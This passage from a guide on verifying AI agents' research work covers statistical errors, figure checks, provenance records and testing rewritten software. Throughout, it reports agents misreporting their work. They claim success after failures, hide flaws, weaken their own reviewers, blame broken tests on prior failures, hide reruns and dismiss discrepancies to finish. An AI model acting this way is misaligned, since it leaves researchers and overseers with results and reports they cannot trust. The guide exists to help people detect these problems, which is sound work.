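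*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions, but recorded a failure only if the developer corrected the agent or objected in the conversation. This rule gives the judge clear evidence, but it leaves out every false claim that the developer believed. A faked uncertainty band would count only if the developer had checked it and complained.

Some false claims of success arise from the way agents summarize long sessions. When a session grows too long, the agent compresses its history into a summary, and the next session starts from that summary. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) found that Claude Code recorded partial output from timed-out commands as confirmed results, which later sessions accepted without rechecking. An agent that reads its own earlier summaries, as Claude did in the physics project, can pass on such an error for weeks. A researcher can guard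 against this by requiring the agent to name the file that contains each result in a summary, and by opening that file.

### Asking the agent what is wrong

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described similar behaviour in the organisation's April 2026 piece *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Drawing mostly on his own work with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, he reported that these models oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mainly on hard tasks whose results are difficult to check. He almost never saw one say that it might have done a poor job.

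In one of his examples, he had agents build a dataset of questions meant to require a model to work out an intermediate fact before answering. In the first version, the questions contained that fact. When he asked to see some of the data, the agent presented a neatly formatted sample without comment. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately pointed out the problem. On another occasion, an agent ran a script to set up new computers, saw that it had failed and reported that the task was done.

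Greenblatt also found limits to using a second AI model as a reviewer. Agents that start their own reviewers sometimes give them instructions that make the review less critical. Reviewers do better when they know what to look for, but they can still believe a misleading write-up, sometimes even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. This is a reason to give a reviewer the code, the data and the raw output without the first agent's description of them.

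He attributes the behaviour to training. If a grader cannot tell good work from work that merely looks good, training rewards both equally. He does not believe the models are deliberately sabotaging anything. He warns that his use is unusual, because he often runs agents unsupervised for a long time on very hard tasks. He expects fewer problems in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. He estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year and about a 45% chance that it would be almost gone.

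*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* drew many replies on the forum LessWrong. An employee of an AI company argued that current models do not strategically cover up their mistakes and generally admit them when asked directly. Greenblatt agreed with the second claim but was less sure of the first. Another reader reported that several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke a test and then claimed that it had already been failing, almost always without checking. Someone else pointed out that people in large organisations also hide mistakes to look competent, and that correcting an AI model might be easier. One reply noted that Anthropic claimed its newly released Opus 4.7 had improved on many of these behaviours.

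Asking the agent directly about its work takes little effort, but the physics project suggests that the wording matters. Claude found nothing when Schwartz asked it to look for mistakes in general, but admitted errors when he asked about a particular term or document. A researcher could therefore ask which of the requested uncertainties the band includes, which numbers in the plotting script the agent chose after seeing the plot, and which command produced each reported value. The agent's answers also need checking, so they should point to lines of code or files that the researcher can open.

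Questioning a model will not uncover a mistake it does not recognise. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum, distinguished between an AI that does not try hard because it mainly aims to appear successful and one that tries hard but is not good enough. Dai suggested the second problem could be more serious, because people readily notice the first in everyday use, while honest mistakes on hard problems can look right to both people and the AI. The leftover ln 4π seems to be such a mistake. Three models from different companies missed it, and a physicist who knew the convention found it.

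## Statistics, figures and reported numbers: agents analysing clinical data

Schwartz had no finished paper to compare his agent's work with, but *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's statistics against a published analysis. The team gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 public data on 7,802 patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London who had a disease that damages central vision. The original researchers had released their data and script, so the correct numbers were known. The team did not give the agent the script or the paper.

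The patients' sight was recorded as the number of letters they could read on a chart. The original study estimated how long patients took to reach 70 letters, how long they stayed there, and how long their sight took to fall to 35 letters or fewer. It used two standard methods for this kind of data, Kaplan-Meier curves and a Cox model. A Kaplan-Meier curve estimates the share of patients who have not yet had the event at each point in time, and it includes people who leave the study early up to the point they leave. A Cox model estimates hazard ratios, and a ratio of 1.43 per five letters means that a patient who starts with five more letters reaches 70 letters at 1.43 times the rate.

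Wu, Fu and colleagues used three prompts. The first asked for research questions, the second asked the agent to write a statistical plan and follow it, and the third supplied a plan the researchers had written. They ran each prompt three times in each of three versions of Claude: the chat window, the coding agent and Cowork, which works most independently. That made 27 runs, 18 of which included an analysis.

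### Good plans and wrong code

All nine of the agent's own plans chose the right methods, and the Kaplan-Meier estimates were almost identical in the 17 runs that finished. Most of the errors were in the details of the code:

| Error | Where it occurred | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A strict inequality (such as > for ≥) in the rule for including patients | 7 of 9 runs with the agent's own plan | 184 of 5,978 patients missing |
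| Number of injections included in the Cox formula against instructions | All 8 finished runs with the researchers' plan | Hazard ratio of 1.22 to 1.26 instead of 1.43 in 4 of them |
| Effect reported per letter, not per five letters | 5 runs | Hazard ratio of 1.075 instead of 1.43 |
| Follow-up time cut into too many rows | 1 run | Concordance of 0.867 instead of 0.749 |
| Summary based on a rerun, with no mention of the crash before it | 1 run | Results did not come from the reported script |

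The missing patients had almost no effect on the main result. The median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every run, whether or not it included the 184 patients. A researcher who checked only the median against the published figure would have accepted all the runs.

The injection error is odd because the plan included an instruction to leave the variable out, with the reason. Wu, Fu and colleagues suggest that models are more reliable at reproducing what a plan describes than at leaving out what it excludes. They recommend comparing the model formula in the code with the plan, line by line.

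Concordance is the probability that a model correctly ranks which of two patients will reach the outcome first. In the run with a concordance of 0.867, the script produced 83,088 rows where the reference had 35,949, so checking the row count would have exposed the problem. The same run also got the direction of another effect wrong, and its summary described the result as a paradox in which patients with better sight at the start kept good sight for a shorter time. Another run claimed that one drug was better at helping patients reach 70 letters, although the original study had found no difference.

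Repeating the analysis did not help, because the three runs in the coding agent all made the same errors. Better plans did not help either. The two best plans led to the worst results and the least detailed plan led to the correct set of patients, but nine plans are too few to establish a pattern.

A researcher with six years of experience in clinical data analysis found the errors by comparing each run with the reference values and reading the code wherever a number differed. The person who wrote the original analysis confirmed the findings. This procedure can miss errors that leave the numbers unchanged.

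The reference analysis also had flaws. Its Cox model assumed that each hazard ratio stays constant over time, but later tests showed that several variables violated this assumption. Neither the original script nor the agents accounted for the clustering of data by patient, and none of the agents tested whether the hazard ratios were constant. When the researchers explicitly asked for such tests, the agents ran them in 17 of 18 runs.

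When asked in a separate session without any files, the model gave one of the right answers, the published figure of 5,978 patients, apparently from memory. Yet its scripts produced 5,794, and its summaries reported that number. An assertion of the expected count, like those the Matsen laboratory uses, would have stopped these scripts.

The study covers one model and one dataset, which people had already cleaned. Newer models may make fewer of these errors, and messier data would probably cause more.

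### Prediction tasks are easier to check

Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues (2026) reported better results in *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research*, published in Cell Reports Medicine. They gave eight language models one prompt per task and ran the code the models returned. The tasks came from the DREAM challenges, competitions in which teams of scientists build prediction models from the same data.

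| Task | Best model-written code | Median team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of pregnancy from blood (error in weeks) | 5.42 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Stage of pregnancy from the placenta (error in weeks) | 1.12 | 2.5 | 1.24 |
| Preterm birth (AUC) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Early preterm birth (AUC) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

The model-written code beat the best team on the placenta task (p = 0.02), was significantly worse on two others, and did not differ significantly on the fourth. It did about as well as the median team on three tasks, so "matched or beat experts" fairly describes only part of the table. Four of the eight models produced no working code.

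Some conditions of the comparison favoured the human teams and others favoured the models. The human teams could use additional data on some tasks, and on three of them they could improve their models with feedback from the test set. The language models had a single attempt. However, the first column shows the best of several programs for each task, chosen by test score, which favours the models for the reason given in the section on leakage. The data also came in tidy tables. Marina Sirota, one of the researchers, told Live Science that they started "in good shape" (*AI-written code can beat humans at biomedical analysis, some studies find*).

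Most of the failures were obvious, such as a script that tried to load a nonexistent package. Code that ran got a score on test data, so bad predictions were immediately visible. Sarwal and colleagues also found no leakage between training and test data in the code of the four successful models. An estimated hazard ratio can't be scored on test data because nobody can observe the true ratio, so a wrong formula can produce a believable number.

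Live Science also describes a study of 293 coding tasks from 39 published biomedical papers. Models working alone got fewer than 40% right, but accuracy rose to 74% when a person reviewed the model's plan before it wrote any code. Reviewing a plan can prevent the choice of a wrong method, but errors introduced later in the code, such as a wrong inequality sign, may explain some of the remaining 26%.

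### Rows and patients

In a constructed example, an agent joins a table of 200 patients to a table with three visits for each, which gives 600 rows. If the agent then computes the standard error of a mean as the standard deviation divided by √n, with n = 600, it counts each patient three times. The script that pooled the results of five seeds made the same kind of mistake.

Suppose the score has an SD of 10 and the mean improvement is 1.1 points. Counting all 600 visits as separate patients gives a standard error of 0.41, so the improvement is 2.7 standard errors from zero and p = 0.007. With the correct n of 200 patients, the standard error is 0.71, the improvement is 1.6 standard errors from zero and p = 0.12. The mistake makes the standard error too small by a factor of √3 (about 1.7) if each patient has the same score at all three visits, or √2 (about 1.4) if scores from different visits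 have a correlation of 0.5.

The following code checks the join and reduces the data to one value per patient:

```python
merged = visits.merge(patients, on="patient_id",
                      validate="many_to_one")
assert len(merged) == len(visits)
print(len(merged), merged["patient_id"].nunique())   # 600 200
per_patient = merged.groupby("patient_id")["score"].mean()
```

The `validate` option stops the script if a patient appears twice in the patient table, which would duplicate that patient's visits. The assertion catches visits that the join dropped because they had no matching patient. Neither checks whether a later line uses the right sample size, so the researcher also has to look at the n in the output of the statistical test.

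A negative control tests the whole calculation. The researcher assigns the 200 patients at random to two imaginary treatments, runs the agent's test and repeats this 1,000 times. Since the treatments do nothing, p should be below 0.05 in about 50 runs. If each patient has the same score at all three visits and the script treats the 200 triplets as 600 independent rows, p will be below 0.05 in about 260 runs. As with the random labels for paraphrases, the random assignment must be by patient. Assigning each row separately would give about 50 runs whether or not the script makes this mistake.

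### Exclusions that nobody reports

The 184 missing patients show how a filter can change who is in a study. *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets* (Rosidi, 2026) gives a smaller example. Rosidi asked GPT-5.6 Terra for the average delivery time in a table of 40 orders and got 2.6 days, counted from the day the parcel was shipped. Counted from the day of the order, the average was 6.09 days.

Both averages also leave out 18 orders that had not been shipped, because a missing date cannot be subtracted. If those orders eventually arrive, they will probably have taken longer than the rest, so even 6.09 days is likely too low. The Kaplan-Meier method is designed for this situation and uses the fact that an order was still undelivered after, say, 20 days.

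Counting the records after every step, as for a grader, also reveals exclusions. The script should print a reason for each loss, and the last count should match the n in the results. For a rule with a threshold, it also helps to count the patients on the boundary:

```python
print((df["followup_days"] > 90).sum(),
      (df["followup_days"] >= 90).sum())
```

If the two numbers differ by exactly the number of missing patients, the inequality is probably the cause. Counting does not show whether an exclusion was justified. A script that removes 12 patients as "outliers" will correctly report that it removed 12, but someone still has to look at those patients and decide whether they should have been excluded.

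### Checking means and percentages by hand

Some reported numbers are arithmetically impossible. Suppose an agent reports that 20 patients rated their pain on a whole-number scale and that the mean was 3.47. The sum of 20 whole numbers is a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 0.05. A sum of 69 gives 3.45 and a sum of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of 20 ratings gives 3.47. Researchers use this check, called the GRIM test, on published papers.

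The impossible mean also gives a clue to the cause:

```python
def possible(mean, n):
    return round(round(mean * n) / n, 2) == mean

print([n for n in range(1, 21) if possible(3.47, n)])
```

The output is `[15, 17, 19]`. The agent may have left out one, three or five patients, perhaps because their ratings were blank. The test catches few errors in large samples, because with 100 or more ratings, every mean reported to two decimal places is possible. It also doesn't apply if patients could give half points.

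Percentages from small samples need an interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would include the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. If a treatment worked for 18 of 20 patients, the success rate is 90%, and the simplest method gives 0.9 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20), or 77% to 103%. A success rate above 100% is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

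With p = 0.9, n = 20 and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The simple method does even worse when all 20 patients respond, giving an interval from 100% to 100%, whereas the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. In Python, `proportion_confint(18, 20, method="wilson")` from the statsmodels package calculates the Wilson interval for 18 responders out of 20.

These intervals are wide enough to change how a comparison should be interpreted. If one treatment works for 18 of 20 patients and another for 14 of 20, the difference of 20 percentage points looks large, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.24. The Wilson interval assumes 20 independent patients, so it is too narrow if the 20 results come from 7 patients with about three visits each.

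### The wrong statistical test

A script can correctly calculate a statistical test that doesn't suit the data. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens using P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. Each task supplies a question and a dataset, and the agent has to choose a test, compute a p-value and decide whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level. The answer key comes from a logged run of the original analysis.

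GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion in 92.9% of attempts at the easy tasks and 58.3% of attempts at the hard ones, which included data with outliers, clustered observations or deliberately added errors. It reached the right conclusion with a p-value close to the correct one in only 64.7% of easy attempts and 30.5% of hard ones. If the correct p-value was 0.01, anything from about 0.002 to 0.04 counted as close.

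In one case, the question was whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the share of cancer cells in the sample. A few extreme values made the relationship highly significant in a linear regression. GPT-5.4 noticed the outliers but used linear regression anyway. A Spearman test, which replaces the values with their ranks and so limits the influence of extreme ones, found no significant relationship.

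Miao and colleagues also trained their own model and examined 213 of its failures. Of these, 78 came from choosing the wrong statistical model or study design and 65 from not dealing with bad data. They found no case where only the calculation was wrong. So recomputing the p-value with the same test on the same rows checks the part least likely to be wrong. The answer key accepts only one analysis per task, though, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been defensible.

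*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) classified errors by type and similarly found that better models misunderstood the question or picked the wrong variables less often, but that errors in choosing or applying a method persisted.

A quick check is to run a second test that makes fewer assumptions and compare the two:

```python
print(stats.pearsonr(df["x"], df["y"]))
print(stats.spearmanr(df["x"], df["y"]))
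```

If only one of the two tests is significant, the researcher should plot the points before trusting either result. Both tests assume independent observations, so they will give matching but wrong results on the 600 rows above.

Even the right test can give a wrong result if the data are an AI model's judgments. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes an analysis in which an AI judge scored the writing quality of students' discussion posts under different conditions. Tests on the judge's scores gave significant p-values, but the real data showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judge's agreement with human raters had looked reassuring (kappa = 0.66), but an overall agreement figure can hide a judge's bias towards one condition. To correct for this, people can grade a random sample from every condition, and the test can then account for the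 judge's errors, as the paper's software, evalstats, does.

### Trying analyses until one works

An agent can run 15 analyses in minutes and report only one. If there is no real effect, a test at the 0.05 level gives a significant result 5% of the time. With 15 independent tests, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result in 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 98% of runs. GPT-6.1-Sol's rate was 88%, about the chance of getting at least one significant result from 41 independent tests. The prompt encourages agents to search for a finding, so these rates don't apply to a researcher who asks one precise question.

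Some agents corrected their p-values for multiple testing, but this did not solve the problem, because they chose which analyses to count after seeing the data. Suppose an agent runs 15 analyses and reports three, one of which has a p-value of 0.01. The usual Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.03 for three tests (still significant) but 0.15 for 15. The transcript shows how many analyses the agent ran, but an agent that first looked at a plot may have ruled out others without running them.

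Gunsilius and colleagues propose a way to measure the selection by replaying the agent:

1. Run the agent's final analysis code on many random subsamples of the data. Divide the subsamples into those where the p-value is at least as low as the reported one and those where it is higher.
2. Reset the agent, give it subsamples from both groups with the original prompt, and record how often it chooses the same analysis.
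3. If it chooses the analysis more often when the result looks good, raise the p-value accordingly.

For example, suppose the reported p-value is 0.02, and the agent chooses the same analysis on 60% of the favourable subsamples and 20% of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.02 × 0.6 / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.2) = 0.058. If the agent chose the analysis equally often in both groups, the p-value would stay at 0.02.

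In simulations, this reduced the rate of false findings to about 5%. On real data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna tried to limit its own search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time.

The method requires many agent runs, and it works poorly if the agent rarely picks the same analysis twice. It assumes that the researcher wrote the prompt without reacting to the results. If someone reads the first answer and asks the agent to "try it without the older patients", nobody can replay that person's decision. The method also does not check for coding errors.

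A simpler precaution is for the researcher to write down the outcome, the exclusions and the test before the agent sees the data. Another is to let the agent explore the data from half of the patients and then run its final script once on the other half. The p-value from the second half is valid, but the standard error is √2 times as large as it would be with all the patients.

Reading the finished report is a weak check on selection among possible analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with different assigned personas reached opposing conclusions from the same data. An AI reviewer approved the methods in 86% of their reports, and a majority of human expert reviewers approved 78%. Each analysis was reasonable by itself, and the reviewers could not see the others. Gunsilius and colleagues found the newest models harder to steer with personas.

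Agents' results also vary when they aren't given personas. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test the same six hypotheses on stock-market data, and their results varied with their choices of method. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that AI analysts given the same question differed in which variables they controlled for, which regression they used and how they calculated standard errors. A researcher can have the agent run every defensible version of an analysis and plot all the estimates together to see how much the result depends on these choices. If the effect is positive in only 22 of 40 versions, rather than 38, readers can learn very little from the single version in the paper.

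### Testing a figure with invented data

A plotting script can draw the wrong picture from correct results. The researcher can test it by running it on invented data whose correct plot is obvious:

```python
fake = pd.concat([
    pd.DataFrame({"arm": arm,
                  "score": [mean - 10] * 50 + [mean + 10] * 50})
    for arm, mean in [("placebo", 20), ("low dose", 40),
                      ("high dose", 80)]
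])
make_figure(fake)
```

Each group has 100 patients, and every score is 10 points above or below the group's mean. The standard deviation is therefore about 10, the standard error about 1 and the 95% confidence interval about ±2. The numbers make several faults easy to recognise:

| What the figure shows | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| "High dose" at 20 and "placebo" at 80 | The script sorted the names alphabetically but not the values |
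| Equal steps from 20 to 40 and from 40 to 80 | A logarithmic axis |
| Error bars of ±10 | Standard deviations |
| Error bars of ±2 | 95% confidence intervals |
| Error bars of ±1 | Standard errors |

A logarithmic axis is often a good choice, but readers need to know that the axis is logarithmic, because equal distances on it mean equal ratios. They also need to know what the error bars show. In this example, standard-deviation bars are ten times as long as standard-error bars, so readers who guess wrong will badly misjudge the uncertainty. To check the legend of a line plot, the researcher can plot data made so that one group rises and the other falls. If the legend is swapped, the group labelled "rising" will fall.

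Testing a plotting script on invented data doesn't reveal a wrong unit, because the script draws whatever number it receives and the label is only text. In the eye study, the hazard ratio of 1.075 is per letter, which gives 1.075⁵ = 1.44 per five letters and matches the reference. A figure that labelled 1.075 "per five letters" would make a strong effect look weak. To check units, the researcher can take one patient from the raw file, convert the value by hand and find that patient in the figure. Testing on invented data also can't detect curves that an agent adjusted to look right, as Claude did in the physics project, if the agent changed the data before plotting.

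A figure can also show the wrong thing. Tang (2026), in *4 tests before you trust vibe-coded results*, had Claude Code write a script to highlight certain genes in a volcano plot. In this kind of plot each dot is a gene, placed horizontally by how much its activity changed and vertically by the strength of the statistical evidence. The script ran without an error and the plot looked perfect, but an identifier in the script belonged to a different gene. Databases identify genes by long codes that few people can read, so the error was hard to see in the script.

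Tang, who directs a bioinformatics group, noticed the error because a gene that should have been much more active did not appear where he expected it. He then compared the identifier with the gene's name. A test with invented data would probably have missed the error, because the plotting code worked. Catching it required a positive control from biology. Tang gives another example of such a control. In samples from women, genes on the Y chromosome should show almost no activity and the gene XIST should show a lot. If the pattern is reversed, someone has probably mixed up the sample labels.

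He also recommends running the code on nonsense input, such as an empty file or misspelled gene names, and checking that it fails. A script that returns a tidy table from such input is probably hiding errors. A biological control covers only what the researcher already expects. If Tang had highlighted a gene he had no expectations about, he would have had to check the identifier itself.

### From a reported number to its source

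For every number in a paper, the researcher should be able to name the file that contains it, the script that produced the file and the version of the script. Git, the standard program for recording changes to code, saves versions as commits. Each commit is a snapshot of the project with a unique code. A record for a constructed study might look like this:

| Number in the paper | File | Script | Commit |
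|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 patients (90%) | `results/response.json` | `response.py` | 3f9c2a1 |
| Hazard ratio 1.43 | `results/cox.json` | `cox_model.py` | 3f9c2a1 |
| 5,978 patients | `results/cox.json` | `cox_model.py` | 3f9c2a1 |

The script can write most of this itself:

```python
def git(*args):
    return subprocess.check_output(["git", *args], text=True).strip()

if git("status", "--porcelain"):
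    raise RuntimeError("Commit all changes before producing results")
record = {"hazard_ratio": float(hr), "patients": int(n),
          "script": __file__, "commit": git("rev-parse", "HEAD"),
          "data": hashlib.sha256(open(raw_file, "rb").read()).hexdigest()}
Path("results/cox.json").write_text(json.dumps(record))
```

The second step stops the script if any file has changed since the last commit, because the recorded version would then not be the one that ran. Git must ignore the results folder, or the first saved result would block the next run. The `data` entry is a fingerprint of the raw file and changes if anyone edits even one value. The paper should read its numbers from the saved result files so that nobody has to copy them.

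This record would have exposed the undisclosed rerun in the eye study, where the summary described results from a corrected script instead of the one that crashed. Wu, Fu and colleagues found the discrepancy by comparing each summary with the log of the run. Apart from that rerun and a few problems with units, the agent's text matched the logs, including those with wrong numbers, so even a perfect match doesn't show whether the analysis is right.

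Rerunning the analysis from the recorded commit shows whether the files produce the reported number. Agents can do some of this work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the data and code of published studies and asked them to reproduce the main findings. Claude Code solved problems with missing or incompatible software by itself. Codex did so less consistently, and with the same prompt it averaged 47.2% accuracy over three runs. Researchers can avoid many of these software problems by saving a list of the software versions with the commit. A successful rerun shows that the result is repeatable but not that it is correct, since the scripts that lost 184 patients will lose them every time.

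The researcher needs to compute the most important numbers a second time from the raw data, by a method as different from the first as possible. Three sessions of the same agent produced the same errors in the eye study, so a fourth would probably have added little. A person who writes a short script from the study's written definitions, without seeing the agent's code, can compute the number of patients, the number of events and the raw difference between the groups in about an hour. If the Cox model shows a large benefit but the raw difference is close to zero, someone should be able to explain which variable accounts for the discrepancy.

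Some checks need only the printed numbers. A hazard ratio's confidence interval is symmetric around the estimate on a logarithmic scale, so the estimate should be the square root of the product of the interval's limits. The original eye study reported a hazard ratio of 1.43 with an interval of 1.40 to 1.46, and √(1.40 × 1.46) is 1.43. If an estimate fails this check, it may come from a different run than its interval. An analysis that included the wrong patients can still pass this check.

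Asking a model to check its own numbers is a poor substitute for checking them by a second method. Rosidi gave models their answers back, told them the figures were for a presentation to executives and asked them to verify everything. In one review, the model corrected a row count but approved a conclusion that was backwards, and in another, the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

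## Rewritten research software tested against the original program

Writing an independent second program to check the first takes a lot of work, but anyone replacing old software can test the new version against the original. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, July 2026) is a field report on eight projects in which coding agents updated, sped up or rewrote research software, mostly for genetics. OpenAI, which sells such agents, coordinated the report, and its staff wrote or co-wrote three of the eight accounts. The teams described their projects after finishing them and reported their own measurements, so the report can't be used to estimate how often such projects fail. Its accounts of what went wrong are more useful.

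### A new aligner and 10,000 yeast reads

To measure which genes are active in a sample, laboratories sequence its RNA as millions of short fragments, called reads. STAR, a widely used program with over 20,000 lines of C and C++, finds where in the genome each read came from. Its developers have stopped maintaining it, so researchers had Claude Code rewrite it in the programming language Rust as rustar-aligner.

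Li and colleagues ran both programs on the same 10,000 yeast reads, with the same settings and genome index. They report 99.815% agreement when the machine reads one end of each fragment (single-end) and 99.883% when it reads both (paired-end). Neither program placed a read that the other could not place.

Both figures leave out ties, which are reads that fit several places in the genome equally well because some stretches occur in several copies. Each program picks one of those places at random, but they use different random number generators. According to *STAR compatibility*, a page by scverse, the software community that now maintains the rewrite, the two programs put 313 single-end reads in different places, a raw agreement of 96.5%. The team found that 299 of these were ties, where both programs had listed the same places but picked different ones. Excluding ties is reasonable, but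 it removes almost all the disagreements, so readers should know about the exclusion.

The page's counts are also slightly inconsistent. Subtracting 299 from 313 leaves 14 reads, but the 99.815% comes from 8,611 matches among 8,627 reads, which leaves 16. The paired-end counts, 16,284 of 16,306, give 99.865%, which the page lists for an earlier version of the program. Someone probably updated the percentage but not the counts.

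A typical experiment has far more than 10,000 reads. With ten million reads and a disagreement rate of 0.185%, the programs would differ on about 18,500 reads, or about 350,000 with the ties. How much this matters depends on which reads they are. If the 18,500 were spread evenly over yeast's roughly 6,000 genes, each gene would be affected by about three reads out of an average of 1,700, which nobody would notice. If they all came from ten genes with 2,000 reads each, those genes would lose more than 90% of their reads and look almost inactive. A laboratory that processed its control samples with STAR and its treated samples with the rewrite would then report ten false discoveries.

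The overall rate is the same in both cases, so the researcher has to examine each disagreement and classify it by cause. For rustar-aligner, one disagreement was a read where the two programs put an inserted letter at different points in a run of identical letters, which has practically no effect on later analysis. In four paired-end cases, the rewrite found a better match than STAR did.

A sample of 10,000 reads can also miss rare bugs. If a bug affects one read in 20,000, there is about a 61% chance that none of the 10,000 triggers it, but ten million reads would include about 500 that do. Yeast is also an easy test in one respect, because STAR specializes in reads that span a gap where the cell has cut a piece out of the RNA, and few yeast genes have such gaps.

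### Running a differential test

Small invented datasets make tests fast and suit early work, but several teams found that real data exposed faults the invented data had missed. Philip Ewels, who had agents combine 15 quality-control tools into one program called RustQC, found that many unusual cases appeared only in datasets of realistic size. Keeping some inputs from the agent also helps, because it can reveal changes tailored to the data the agent has seen. In a project to speed up hifiasm, a program that assembles genomes, early proposals included fixing the size of data structures to fit the small development dataset.

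The researcher must then decide which outputs to compare. The yeast comparison covered each read's position and four other fields. When the team ran rustar-aligner in a complete analysis pipeline, it found that the program reported twice the correct average read quality. Sequencing files often store a quality score as a character whose code is the score plus 33, and the rewrite had added 33 where it should not have. Typical scores are in the thirties, so this doubled the average. The agreement rate could not reveal the error because the comparison did not include quality.

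Counts, names and text from the two programs should match exactly. Decimal numbers often can't, because computers round after each operation, so they need a tolerance. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001 and `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. Programs that rely on random sampling need a wider tolerance. The team that rewrote bayesm, a statistics package, let a parameter's estimated mean differ by up to 0.25 standard deviations of that parameter's estimated distribution. The largest difference in its main comparison was 0.237 standard deviations.

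The researcher should set the tolerance before seeing any differences. Ewels found that agents nearly always detected small discrepancies but declared them "scientifically valid" or "acceptable" to finish the task. The choice of measure also matters. Predictions from HART, a bayesm extension, had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's, although 11 of its 14 coefficients fell outside the 0.25 limit. Correlation ignores a constant shift or a change of scale, so predictions that are all 10% too small can still have a correlation of 1.

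If the final outputs differ, the researcher looks for the first step where the programs diverge. This function assumes that each program has saved its values after every step, in order:

```python
def first_difference(old, new, tol=1e-9):
    for step in old:
        a, b = np.asarray(old[step]), np.asarray(new[step])
        if a.shape != b.shape:
            return step, a.shape, b.shape
        bad = np.argwhere(~np.isclose(a, b, rtol=tol, atol=tol,
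                                      equal_nan=True))
        if len(bad):
            return step, bad[0]
```

Suppose two versions of a scoring script report accuracies of 70.0% and 70.2%. If a function that compares their intermediate results returns `('cleaned', (400,), (398,))`, the new version lost two rows while cleaning the data, and nobody needs to search the scoring code until that is fixed.

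The rustar-aligner team's agents got stuck at about 90% agreement with STAR. Some bugs compensated for others, so fixing one made the agreement worse, and the agent undid the fix. For example, suppose a program counts positions from 1 when it should count from 0, and a later function subtracts 1 from most of them to compensate. Correcting the first mistake alone puts most positions off by one. To find such bugs, the team let the agent add print statements to the rewrite and to a copy of STAR, and followed single reads through both programs to the point where they diverged. The team also had to let the agreement rate fall temporarily.

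In *Static analysis-guided agentic AI translation enables Rust*, Henriksson (2026) automated part of the search for errors in translated programs. He had agents translate about 40 research programs and brought 35 to a usable state. One of his tools, tracehash, records a fingerprint of each function's inputs and outputs in both programs. If the inputs match but the outputs differ, the fault is in that function. This only works if the functions in the two programs correspond, so he told the agents to turn each original function into exactly one new one. Common mistakes included a changed order of arithmetic, number types too small for the values, and calls to the wrong one of several similar functions. Repeated file-by-file audits by the agents did not remove all the errors, and tests on real data found more.

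### When the original is wrong or does not exist

A differential test shows whether two programs agree. Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet left out five countries by mistake, and a faithful translation would repeat the error and pass the test. A correct program would fail it. BamSurgeon, the standard tool for inserting known mutations into real sequencing data, left a recognisable trace on practically all the reads it edited, about 1,971 per run. HelixForge, which does the same job, left the trace on 0.4 reads per run on average. Matching BamSurgeon's output would have meant reproducing the flaw, so the evaluation of HelixForge compared how often each mutation appeared in the data with the requested frequency. The average error fell from 0.076 to 0.034.

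A new experiment has no original program to test against, and a slow, simple version written for comparison may contain the same misunderstanding as the fast one.

The bayesm team faced this problem when it had its agents add a new sampling method. The method explores a parameter's possible values in steps, which should be long for parameters with a wide range and short for those with a narrow one. The agents reversed this scaling. The new method still agreed with the old one on simulated data where all parameters had roughly the same range, but it failed on a model in which one range was about nine times as wide as the others. Test inputs should therefore vary in whatever the code is supposed to adjust for.

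Another bug didn't show up in the comparison of means, but the team found it by simulation-based calibration. This check picks a "true" parameter value at random from the range the model assumes, simulates data from it, runs the method on the data and records where the true value ranks among the method's draws. With 99 draws there are 100 possible ranks, and over many repetitions each should come up 1% of the time. The ranks for one parameter were clearly uneven, which revealed the bug. The check can't show whether the model suits the real data, because the simulated data always come from the model.

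### Properties that must hold for every input

Even if nobody knows the right answer for an input, the answers for two related inputs may have a known relation. A property-based test can check such a relation, and a library such as Hypothesis for Python searches for inputs that break it.

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 that read 100 Python packages, inferred rules the code should follow from the documentation and the code itself, and tested whether it followed them. Some of the researchers were Anthropic staff. The agent wrote 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% worth reporting to the package's developers. The sample is small, and the reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the cases. Of the 21 reports that a scoring step ranked highest, 18 were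 valid. Each valid bug cost about $10 to find.

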